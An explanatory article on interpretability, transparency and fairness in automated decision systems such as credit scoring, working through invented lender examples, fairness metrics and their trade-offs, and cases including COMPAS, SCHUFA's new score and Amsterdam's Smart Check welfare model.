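# Interpretability, Transparency and Fairness in Automated Decision Systems

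## What interpretability, transparency and fairness mean

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make decisions about people or produce scores that a clerk or official then acts on. Banks use them to choose who gets a loan, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to pick which businesses to inspect. Most of these systems use a statistical model. Its builders take records of past cases, such as borrowers who did or did not repay, and fit a formula that turns facts about a new person into a prediction. Each of these facts, such as income or the number of missed payments, is called a feature.

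People who worry about automated decision systems usually want them to be interpretable, transparent and fair. A system is interpretable if a person can follow how its model turns inputs into an output. It is transparent if a given party, such as an applicant, a regulator or a journalist, can get information about it, ranging from the fact that it exists to its data, code and test results. Fairness has several exact definitions, which are partly incompatible. Policymakers especially favor openness. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) cites a survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents mentioned transparency or explainability.

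Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that accuracy figures give little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race. People who want fairness therefore often demand models they can understand. Fairness does not require transparency, however, and a model that is easy to understand can still discriminate.

### A lender with a two-line rule

To illustrate these definitions, suppose a lender sorts its applicants into five income bands, numbered 0 to 4. An applicant's score is 10 times their band number, minus 15 if they have moved house often. The lender approves everyone who scores at least 20.

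The applicants belong to two groups, A and B, which differ in a protected characteristic, a trait such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. Each group has 500 applicants, with 20% in each income band. The groups otherwise differ only in how often their members move. In every income band, frequent movers make up 20% of A and 60% of B.

An applicant who has not moved passes in band 2 or higher, which is three of the five bands. A frequent mover passes only in band 4, with 25 points, and fails in band 3, with 15.

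| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who rarely moved | 400 | 200 |
| Approved among them (60%) | 240 | 120 |
| Applicants who moved often | 100 | 300 |
| Approved among them (20%) | 20 | 60 |
| Approved in all | 260 of 500 (52%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |

The rule does not use group membership, but A's approval rate is 52% and B's is 36% because moving house is a proxy. A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a protected characteristic.

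### What it takes to follow a model

The lender's rule is about as interpretable as a model can get, but models can be interpretable in different ways. Lipton complained that researchers often used the word "interpretability" without agreeing on what it meant, and he split the concept into several properties.

Simulatability is the strictest of them. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Anyone can do that by hand with the lender's rule. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but the limits of human patience and memory do not vary much from person to person. A model's size therefore matters more than its type. Decision trees, which sort people by a chain of yes-or-no questions, are a standard example of a readable model, but a tree with thousands of branches is not readable. Lipton noted that the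 path a single applicant takes through a huge tree may still be short. A clerk might therefore follow each decision without ever understanding the whole tree.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp on its own, as "minus 15 for frequent moves" does. Even a model with simple arithmetic loses this property when its builders feed it heavily processed or anonymous features. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) likewise sets one requirement for the model's structure and another for its variables in its definition, since a threshold on a transformed variable may mean nothing to the official who has to apply it. Even parts that are easy to understand can mislead. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In Lipton's example, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative,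 depending on whether the model also contains indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity, so someone who reads the weight as a fact about vaccines will be wrong in at least one of those cases.

Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, is a property of the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a unique solution, even on unseen data. Neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of adjustable weights, had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. This property is far from what an applicant would care about. It gives some confidence that retraining will go smoothly, but people may still be unable to understand the resulting model.

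The three properties may not be nested, although *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, treats every simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. A person can add up a short column of points for features labelled V1 to V5 without knowing what V3 is. The nesting holds only if "thinking through the model" already includes understanding the features, and in that case it is true by definition.

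Lipton concluded that no family of models is inherently interpretable. Linear models often need elaborate hand-made features to match the accuracy of neural networks that work on nearly raw data, and those features make them less decomposable. Later work reflects this conclusion in practice. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by Lipton's three properties, but limits the depth of standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

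A separate method produces post-hoc explanations after a model is trained. They describe the model's behaviour without necessarily showing how it works. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, give each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. Human explanations are probably post-hoc too, since, as Lipton remarked, the processes by which people make decisions and explain them may be distinct. Because a post-hoc explanation can be plausible but wrong, it raises the question of fidelity, or how accurately it describes what the model does. This question does not arise when someone reads the model itself.

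### Who can see what

Lipton used "transparency" to mean the opposite of a black box, which is close to interpretability. Regulators usually use the term more broadly, and some writers combine the two meanings. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), for example, defines transparency as both the accessibility and the understandability of a system's workings to people without technical training. Distinguishing access from understanding is useful because a system can provide one without the other.

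*How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a company hides its model to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming it. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people affected by code cannot read it. The third is the complexity of machine learning at scale, where even the system's engineers cannot trace in human terms how thousands of interacting features produced a result. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and training or expert help makes up for missing skill, but neither does much about complexity.

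Suppose the small lender keeps its rule secret. The rule is not transparent, because applicants cannot learn that moving house lowered their scores by 15 points. It is still interpretable, because a single leaked sentence would be enough to explain it. Now suppose a rival lender uses a neural network with millions of weights and publishes everything, including the code and the training data. That network is transparent but not interpretable, because nobody can say in plain terms why it refused a particular person.

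Even though the published network is unreadable, outsiders can investigate its group outcomes more easily than those of the first lender's secret rule. They could run the network on ten thousand made-up applicants and count the approvals in each group, but only the first lender can do that with its rule.

Transparency also depends on who receives the information. O'Shaughnessy's examples range from US credit law, which requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, to an Idaho statute that requires broad openness about the data and models behind pretrial risk scores. Applicants can do little with source code, and regulators need more than the reasons given to one person. O'Shaughnessy also draws on Metcalf and colleagues' account of accountability, which requires someone to supply information, a forum to evaluate it, and consequences to follow from the evaluation. When only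 a system's developer sees the information, the same company supplies it, evaluates it and decides the consequences.

Germany has a real case similar to the invented one. In March 2026 SCHUFA, the credit bureau whose files cover nearly every adult in the country, introduced what it calls the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks. The score runs from 100 to 999 points and has twelve criteria, whose points anyone can add up. The age of a person's oldest bank contract, for instance, earns from 0 points for a contract of less than three months to 69 for one of at least 20 years. The old system had 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?* One of the twelve that remain is the age of the current address, so a recent move can lower the score, much as it does at the small lender. According to SCHUFA's *Are all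 corporate customers already receiving the new score?*, about a quarter of the companies that had used its older industry scores were using the new one, and SCHUFA expected about half of all customers to do so by the end of 2026.

Some consumers found the new score hard to follow. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, reviews complaints that advice centres recorded between March and May. People said their scores had dropped at the changeover although their finances had not changed. One person with more than 300,000 euros at hand and no debts got 695 points. Another asked how the calculation worked and received a general description. The federation selected striking cases, so they cannot show how common such problems are, but they do show what a public points table can leave out. One person asked, "What does my flat have to do with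 my finances?" That person could calculate the score but could not see a sensible meaning for one of its parts, so for them it was simulatable but not decomposable, the combination that the nested scheme rules out.

A 22-year-old raised a different objection, that the score counts short contracts and short tenancies as risk even though they are normal at that age. This complaint is about fairness, so making the score clearer would not answer it.

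### Ways to measure fairness

Anti-discrimination law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact, which means that a neutral rule burdens a protected group disproportionately without adequate justification. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that a rule the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised in April 2026 drops disparate impact under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) pointed out that disparate impact still applies in housing law and in some states.

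On its face, the small lender's rule involves no disparate treatment, because group membership is not an input. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, called ignoring protected characteristics "fairness through unawareness" and judged it ineffective, because other features can encode the same information. If the lender had picked the moving penalty to keep B out, the same scorecard would involve disparate treatment. Whether there is disparate impact depends on the justification, and the lender has an argument only if frequent movers default far more often than other people with the same income.

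Statisticians have defined these ideas numerically. The simplest definition is demographic parity, which holds when both groups have the same approval rate. The lender's approval rates are 52% and 36%, a gap of 16 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio divides the disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's, which here gives 0.69. Under a common rule of thumb, the 80% rule, a ratio below 0.8 calls for further inquiry but does not settle whether the lender's decision rule is justified.

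Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity as a definition of fairness for two reasons. A lender could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in group A and at random in group B, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. And if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who will repay. They proposed equalized odds instead, which requires both groups to have the same approval rate among people who would repay, and the same approval rate among people who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, keeps only the condition on those who would repay.

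Calibration by group requires predicted probabilities to match actual outcomes within each group. If a model gives a set of people an 80% chance of repaying, about 80% of those in group A and about 80% of those in group B should repay. Otherwise, a loan officer would have reason to interpret the same score differently depending on the applicant's group. Predictive parity is a related criterion that applies to the decision rather than the score. It requires the share of approved people who repay to be equal across groups.

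The small lender example gives approval rates but no repayment figures, so it cannot be used to calculate any of these later measures. Real lenders have a similar problem, because they never find out whether the people they turned away would have repaid.

### Why the measures conflict

In general, no system can meet all of these conditions, though each sounds like something any decent system should meet. Suppose that a different lender's two groups repay at different rates, 80% in A and 60% in B, and that someone knows who would have repaid.

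| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 400 | 300 |
| Approved among them | 360 (90%) | 270 (90%) |
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Approved among them | 40 (40%) | 30 (15%) |
| Share of approved people who repay | 90% | 90% |

Equal opportunity holds because 90% of good borrowers in each group get a loan. Predictive parity also holds. But equalized odds fails because 40% of would-be defaulters in group A get a loan, compared with 15% in group B. The lender could raise B's figure to 40% by approving 80 of its would-be defaulters instead of 30, but then only 77% of B's approved borrowers would repay, and predictive parity would no longer hold.

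This is no quirk of the chosen numbers. Write p for the share of a group that would repay and PPV for the share of approved people who do. Counting the approved people in each row of the table gives

share of defaulters approved = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × share of repayers approved.

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this relation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, in which critics and defenders had each relied on a different measure.

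In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores. They considered calibration by group alongside two conditions that generalise equalized odds. The average score must be the same in both groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal repayment rates or prediction is perfect.

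If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its repayment rate p. It is also the weighted average of x, the average score of repayers, and y, the average score of defaulters, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. If x and y are the same in both groups while p differs, the equation can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0. Every repayer then has a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0, and no real lender predicts that well. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal repayment rates or nearly perfect prediction.

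They declined to say which condition to give up, but stressed that the result holds whether the scores come from an algorithm or from human judgement. A lender cannot avoid the conflict by switching to a more readable model or by publishing the model.

### Fairness without a look inside

The measures above use only the decisions or scores, people's group membership and, for some measures, what happened afterwards. Hardt and colleagues called such measures "oblivious" because they do not depend on the features or the form of the model. Fairness in this statistical sense can therefore vary independently of interpretability and transparency. For example, the small lender's rule sorts people into ten types, based on five income bands and whether they move frequently. A neural network that made the same decision for each type would have the same ratio of 0.69, whether it was secret or published.

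The disparity can also change while the rule's interpretability and transparency stay the same. If the scorecard is unchanged but only 20% of group B are frequent movers, as in group A, both groups have an approval rate of 52% and the ratio is 1. The rule is as easy to read as before, and the same people may read it. The disparity came from the rule and the applicants together, and the scorecard contains only the rule.

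In the same paper, Hardt and colleagues proved that oblivious measures cannot distinguish between situations that produce identical statistics through different causes. People might well call one such situation fair and another unfair. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the features and some assumptions about what causes what.

A model can be more interpretable for some demographic groups than for others. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) examined hybrid models, in which a readable component handles some cases and a black box handles the rest. In nearly every experimental setting, the readable component handled a smaller share of cases from some groups than from others. In one dataset of US criminal defendants, that share was generally lowest for African-Americans, even among hybrids that sent a similar proportion of all cases to the readable component. A lender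 using such a model could truthfully call it partly interpretable even if most of the readable decisions went to one group.

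## What a readable model shows about discrimination

Anyone who can read a model in full can check whether it uses a protected characteristic. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) described a 1928 points table for predicting which offenders would violate parole. It counted being a "recent immigrant" against them, which a reader can see without statistics. Models whose features all look acceptable are harder to assess, and how much a reviewer can learn about them depends partly on how they work.

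### Models built for reading

A scorecard gives whole-number points for a few facts about a person and adds them up. Experts used to choose the points by hand, but a program called RiskSLIM chooses them from data. It looks for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that predict past outcomes well, and it penalizes each feature it uses, which keeps the card short. One of its cards predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It adds points for a longer arrest record, for an arrest under a local ordinance and for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts a point for being 40 or older. A total of 1 means a 50% risk and the maximum of 4 means 95.3%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. A reviewer can see every feature, whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk, and how much it counts relative to the others. On this card, for example, being 18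 to 24 counts as much as an arrest under a local ordinance.

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements, in which the first one that fits a person decides the case. The CORELS program searches for the list with the lowest sum of its error rate and a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. For defendants in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. The first rule explicitly treats men and women differently. If a lender had a rule refusing loans to "men aged 18 to 20", the text of the rule would show disparate treatment.

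Additive models are more flexible because they replace the fixed points with a curve for each feature. A person's score is the sum of the heights of the curves at that person's values. A curve for income might rise steeply and then level off, which a single weight cannot represent.

Explainable boosting machines are additive models that build their curves from small decision trees. The training program takes one feature, fits a small tree to the model's remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the model and moves on to the next feature. It repeats this cycle many times. Because each tree uses only one feature, the program can add up the income trees into a single income curve. The model may also include tables for pairs of features, such as income and loan size. A reviewer can look for odd shapes in the curves. If the score drops suddenly at one length of residence, for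 example, the reviewer should ask who falls just below that length.

Monotonicity constraints restrict the shape of a model without necessarily making it readable. A lender can require that a higher income never lowers the score when everything else stays the same. In tree-based models, the training program enforces this by rejecting any split that would break the rule. The reviewer then knows the direction of income's effect, but not its size, even if the model is far too large to read. The guarantee also applies only to comparisons between people who are otherwise identical. The small lender's scorecard satisfies the constraint for income, but its adverse impact ratio is 0.69.

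### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building a black box and explaining it afterwards. A separate explanation cannot match the black box in every case, because an explanation that did could replace it. People who rely on the explanation may therefore misunderstand some of the model's decisions without knowing which ones.

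Large models also make clerical mistakes more likely. The questionnaire for COMPAS, the reoffending score, has more than 130 entries. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one. A judge who knows something that is not in the database, such as how serious the current crime was, can adjust a risk score sensibly only after seeing what went into it. Rudin claimed that bias is much easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model, but supported this with argument rather than an experiment.

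Rudin called it a myth that readable models predict less well on tables of data with meaningful features, the kind most lenders have. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came when the team read its models, found errors in the data and corrected them. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team won a prize with an additive model that needed no separate explanation. According to Rudin, the interpretable models performed as well as the explained black boxes.

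Rudin also gave a theoretical reason to expect such results. For a finite dataset, many models usually predict about equally well, and Rudin called this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model. Rudin presented this as a conjecture about typical data. Even when a readable model exists, finding it can be a hard computational problem.

Rudin therefore proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, shared Rudin's distrust of after-the-fact explanations but thought that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, and that policymakers should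 face this openly. In credit, researchers have often found that complex models are more accurate and produce smaller disparities, so Rudin's contest result does not settle the matter for lenders. The weaker proposal would still be useful if Rudin is wrong about accuracy, since it would show how much less accurate the readable models are.

### What the lender's weights leave out

The small lender's scorecard gives 10 points per income band, subtracts 15 for frequent moves and approves at 20. In both groups, 60% of people who rarely move pass and 20% of frequent movers do. A group's approval rate is therefore

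approval rate = 60% − 40% × share of frequent movers.

The rule does not contain that last number. If 20% of group A are frequent movers, the adverse impact ratio falls below 0.8 once the share in group B passes 46%. If 10% of group B were frequent movers, its approval rate would be 56%, higher than group A's 52%. The same two weights can therefore put either group at a disadvantage.

The size of a weight is also a poor guide to its effect. Scores without the penalty come in steps of ten, so a penalty of 1 point leads to the same decisions as a penalty of 10. Either one gives approval rates of 56% and 48% in the original groups, a ratio of 0.86. The ratio drops to 0.69 at 11 points and stays there up to 20, so cutting the penalty from 20 points to 11 would not improve it.

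Reading the rule does help in one respect, because the reviewer then knows to look up how often people in each group move. If the rule were secret, the reviewer would have to guess that moving mattered.

Even this help becomes less reliable when features overlap. Suppose the lender adds a second feature, renting a home, and all the frequent movers rent and nobody else does. Subtracting 15 points for moving and none for renting gives the same scores as subtracting 10 for moving and 5 for renting, or subtracting 40 for moving and adding 25 for renting. All three versions fit the data equally well, but someone who saw only the last would conclude that the lender rewards tenants. Real features seldom overlap perfectly, but when they overlap heavily, a small change in the training data can shift weight from one to the other while barely changing the predictions. Deleting a suspicious feature may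 not help, because a refitted model can recover most of its effect from the remaining features.

### Rules that look sensible

Reviewers often judge a feature by whether it makes sense to them. Missed payments seem relevant to a loan, while how long someone has lived at their address may not. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two complaints that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can give a sensible description of its rules, and non-intuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should hold. The person who asked what a flat had to do with their SCHUFA score was complaining that the score was non-intuitive, so a clearer points table would not have helped.

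Selbst and Barocas argued that people usually rely on intuition, without admitting it, when they move from describing a rule to judging it. Intuition works badly for judging machine learning models, which users often value for finding patterns that nobody would have guessed. An odd rule may be accurate and harmless, while a familiar one may cause much of the harm because reviewers who find it natural never check how it affects each group. They therefore wanted explanations of the model itself and of how developers built it, which documentation can help provide.

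The law professor Talia Gillis made a related criticism of fair lending law, under which reviewers have traditionally checked which inputs a lender uses. Gillis (2022) called applying this approach to algorithms the "input fallacy", because a flexible model can combine many proxies for race, so race can still affect prices when it is excluded from the inputs. Gillis's *Discriminating Credit Algorithms* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2020) also applies the criticism to proposals to exclude proxies, to allow only pre-approved inputs, and to neutralise the effect of protected characteristics statistically.

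The evidence comes from a simulation in *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing* (Gillis, 2023), in which a lender fits a model to 2,000 old customers and uses it to set prices for 2,000 new ones. The borrowers come from a Boston mortgage dataset, but Gillis had to simulate their default rates. The simulation can therefore show that the mechanism works on realistic applicants, but not how large the effect is at any actual bank.

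Gillis and the economist Jann Spiess also warned that forbidding inputs can widen price gaps. The small lender shows how something similar could happen with approvals. Suppose that frequent moves predict default in group A but not in group B, whose members move often because they can only get short leases. A lender that ignores group membership fits a single penalty for everyone. A lender that used group membership could drop the penalty for B, raising B's approval rate from 36% to 60%. But it would then be treating the groups differently, and a reviewer who checked only the inputs would object even though the result looks fairer.

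### When simplicity widens the gap

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) argues that simplifying a model can itself hurt a disadvantaged group. It proves two theorems about this under a few assumptions.

Each applicant has a set of features and a true value to the decision-maker, such as the chance of repaying. Applicants with the same features have the same value, whichever group they belong to. Group B is disadvantaged because good features are rarer among its members. More precisely, the higher the value of a combination of features, the higher the ratio of group A members to group B members who have it. The model also excludes coincidences in which different sets of applicants happen to have the same average value.

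A simple model, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan define it, fixes some features and ignores the rest. This sorts applicants into cells, and everyone in a cell is assigned the cell's average value. Short decision trees and models that drop variables both work this way. The lender approves people from the best cell downwards until it runs out of money. Kleinberg and Mullainathan measure efficiency by the average value of the approved applicants and equity by B's share of the approvals.

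Here is an invented example with 500 applicants in each group.

| Applicants | Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income and savings | 95% | 200 | 50 |
| Steady income only | 80% | 150 | 100 |
| Savings only | 70% | 100 | 150 |
| Neither | 50% | 50 | 200 |

The lender can make 200 loans. For simplicity, it looks only at whether people have a steady income and picks at random from the 500 who do. The table below compares this rule with three others.

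| Rule | Expected to repay | Loans to B |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 87.5% | 60 |
| Income only, but members of B who also have savings go first | 88.8% | 83 |
| Income, with A ahead of B | 88.6% | 0 |
| Income and savings, ignoring group | 95% | 40 |

The first theorem concerns the step from the first row to the second. For any simple model, there is a more complex one that is at least as efficient and equitable however many loans the lender makes, and strictly better on both measures for some number of loans. The proof relies on finding people whom the simple model groups with others whose chance of repaying is different. In the example, these are the 50 members of B with both income and savings. The simple model gives them an 87.5% chance of repaying, but 95% of them would repay, so moving them to the front improves both measures. The hard part is proving that such an improvement always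 exists.

The second theorem concerns the third row. If the lender knew about savings, group membership would not improve its predictions, because 95% of people with both features repay in either group. When it ignores savings, group membership becomes informative. Among people with a steady income, 88.6% of A and 85% of B would repay, since more of A's members also have savings. A lender that cares only about repayment therefore has a reason to put A first, and B gets no loans. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that any model that ignores group membership and treats people of different value as the same creates this incentive.

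"Ban the box" policies stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after such policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record relied more on race.

The fourth row of the table complicates the argument, because the full model that ignores group gives B only 40 loans, fewer than the simple rule does. Kleinberg and Mullainathan worked through a similar case and acknowledged that the simple rule could be more equitable there. They proved that some complex model beats the simple one, but in this example that model singles out members of B for better treatment. If the groups were defined by race, this would be disparate treatment by a US lender. Kleinberg and Mullainathan replied that in many settings the groups differ in something a decision-maker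 may lawfully consider, such as geographic disadvantage, and that lawmakers need to know what is lost by banning the use of group membership.

Defenders of readable models also argue that a model can be readable without being simple in this sense. A scorecard that gives 2 points for a steady income and 1 for savings ranks all four types of applicant correctly and merges none of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accepted that simplification is only one route to interpretability, and that interpretable models may be easier to audit. Their result is therefore a much stronger argument against leaving out useful information, as a three-rule list does, than against showing people the formula.

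Rudin's Rashomon argument was not written as a reply to the theorems, but it raises doubts about how much they matter in practice. The theorems assume that the true values are known, and they do not quantify the loss. Real lenders have only limited data, and several models may fit it equally well. If savings added almost nothing to what income already revealed, dropping them would do little harm to anyone. How much a simple model disadvantages group B therefore needs to be measured on each dataset.

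### COMPAS, a readable model that nobody could read

COMPAS, which courts across the US use, may not be a complicated model. It is secret because its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), treats the formula as proprietary, and outsiders have disagreed for years about what it contains.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to COMPAS scores from Broward County. Race had a large weight even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that being African-American raised a person's score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, disputed this, noting that ProPublica had assumed that scores fell linearly with age. They examined the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with almost no other risk factors. These scores fell steeply with age among the young, more slowly after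 about 33, and more slowly still after 50.

In the Broward data, African-American defendants tended to be younger, so if the effect of age is curved and a model fits it with a straight line, some of the error can appear as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder. Their best method had a typical error of 0.506 with race as an input and 0.520 without it. They inferred that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for. But they lacked the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and the 10 on substance abuse, some of which could be proxies for race. Their finding undermines ProPublica's inference but does not show that COMPAS is free of such proxies.

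The straight-line assumption was natural because Northpointe's own guide for practitioners printed a formula that multiplied age by a weight. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and her co-authors reported Northpointe's reply that this was an informal description, and objected, "It is an equation!" The two sides also disagreed about the number of inputs. Critics cited 137, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* said most of those measure a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and her colleagues agreed that the violence score uses at most 26. A published formula would have settled both questions.

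Secrecy also harmed individuals. After Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole, he noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form. Because the formula was secret, he could not show that the mistake had changed his score.

Publishing COMPAS would not have ended the argument about fairness. Rudin and colleagues tested a model that used only age, and it was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, which compared error rates between racial groups. A model with one feature is as readable as a model can be, but a reader could not see that disparity without knowing the ages of the defendants in each group.

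### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Unlike Northpointe, Amsterdam disclosed how its system worked. The city's welfare department developed Smart Check to identify social assistance applications that an employee should investigate further. When a reporter asked for the code and documents in 2023, the city handed over everything immediately, according to *The Limits of Ethical AI* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom used to waiting months or years for such material. Officials were confident that they had built a fair system.

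According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points and learned from past cases. The entry also mentions a bias analysis covering characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a weaker source because it is a blog post by a technology speaker, identifies the model as an explainable boosting machine and describes its 15 inputs as non-sensitive. If that is right, officials could have looked at a curve for every input and found no protected characteristic.

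The city found the bias by comparing results between groups. In early tests, according to the same blog post, the model unfairly targeted migrants and men. The city then reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more in fitting the model, and piloted the revised version on real applications. Some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the 2025 investigation by Lighthouse, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. Amsterdam found the system "still not fair and effective", the Fund also reported, and ended the project.

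The city's openness let journalists study several versions of the model and data on real applicants, and the city's own testing gave it grounds to stop. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* recounts that Rotterdam, by contrast, had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that the French social security agency CNAF had never audited its own model for bias.

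In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, fairness researcher Hilde Weerts told Cursor that people can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's experience partly supports this. Tests on past cases revealed the first bias before the model scored any live applications, but only the pilot showed how the corrected model would treat new applicants.

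## What documentation of a model's construction reveals

The small lender's scorecard is two lines long, but a reader cannot tell why an applicant loses 15 points for moving house. The lender may have fitted the penalty to past loans, or a manager may have made it up. The card also doesn't show whose loans the lender used or what it counted as a default. Only the people who built the model know these things, and outsiders can check them only if the builders wrote them down.

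### How discrimination gets into a credit model

Builders first choose a target, the outcome that the model learns to predict. If the target is default, somebody has to define it, perhaps as a payment 90 days late within two years. If staff phone some late payers to arrange a new date and send others straight to collections, the second group will have more recorded defaults even if both groups' finances are the same.

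A lender may also want to predict something other than default. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a guide from the US national bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), gives the example of a bank that adds a second score for how likely people are to carry a balance from month to month. Such a bank turns away creditworthy applicants who always pay in full. To find discrimination in the choice of target, a reviewer needs the target's exact definition and a comparison of how each group fares under other reasonable definitions.

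The next choice is the sample of past borrowers. Suppose that in group A, 30% of frequent movers and 10% of other borrowers default, while in group B, 10% of both default. As before, 20% of group A and 60% of group B are frequent movers.

| Past borrowers in the sample | Frequent movers who default | Others who default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 from A, 100 from B | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| 500 from A, 500 from B | 15% | 10% | 5 points |

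Moving looks three times as risky in the first sample as in the second, and members of B are penalized for a pattern that exists only in A. Listing the number of people in each group and their default rate would expose the problem. The OCC's guide told banks to show that the people in the development data resembled their current customers. This mattered most for scorecards that vendors had built from many lenders' pooled data.

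Past refusals are harder to handle because nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose 100 frequent movers from group B once applied to a strict loan officer, who approved 40, and 4 of those 40 defaulted. If the builders leave out the 60 refusals, the default rate is 10%. If they count every refusal as a default, the rate is 64%, and the new model learns the officer's strictness as if it were the applicants' own risk. Leaving the refusals out is also a guess, since the officer may have picked the 40 for strengths missing from the data. The file should therefore give the number of refusals in each group and explain how the builders treated them.

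Builders then select features, which can introduce proxies. A readable model already shows which features it uses. Documentation can also show which ones the builders tried and dropped, why they did so, and where the values came from. For example, a clerk who decides whether a job counts as "stable" can favour one group before the model runs. The OCC also warned banks against features that have little influence on the score but put a protected group at a significant disadvantage. To apply that test, a reviewer needs to know how much each feature contributes to accuracy and how it affects approval rates.

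During training, the program usually minimises the average error over the whole sample. If only a tenth of the sample comes from B, mistakes about B add little to that average. Builders also tend to fit many models and keep one. Another model might have predicted defaults just as well while approving more people from B. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative, meaning one that serves the same business purpose with a smaller disparity. A reviewer cannot identify the other candidates from the finished model, and so needs a list of them with the accuracy and adverse impact ratio of each.

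The ratio also depends on the threshold. The small lender approves at 20 points, which gives a ratio of 0.69. With the same weights and applicants, the ratio would be 0.78 at 10 points and 0.50 at 30. Staff can also overrule the cut-off. If they approve 24 of the 240 people from A who fell short (10%) and 8 of the 320 from B (2.5%), the ratio drops to 0.66 even though the scorecard is unchanged. The OCC advised banks to track overrides by reason, including those based on "gut feeling", and its examiners compared overridden cases with applicants from other groups who had similar scores.

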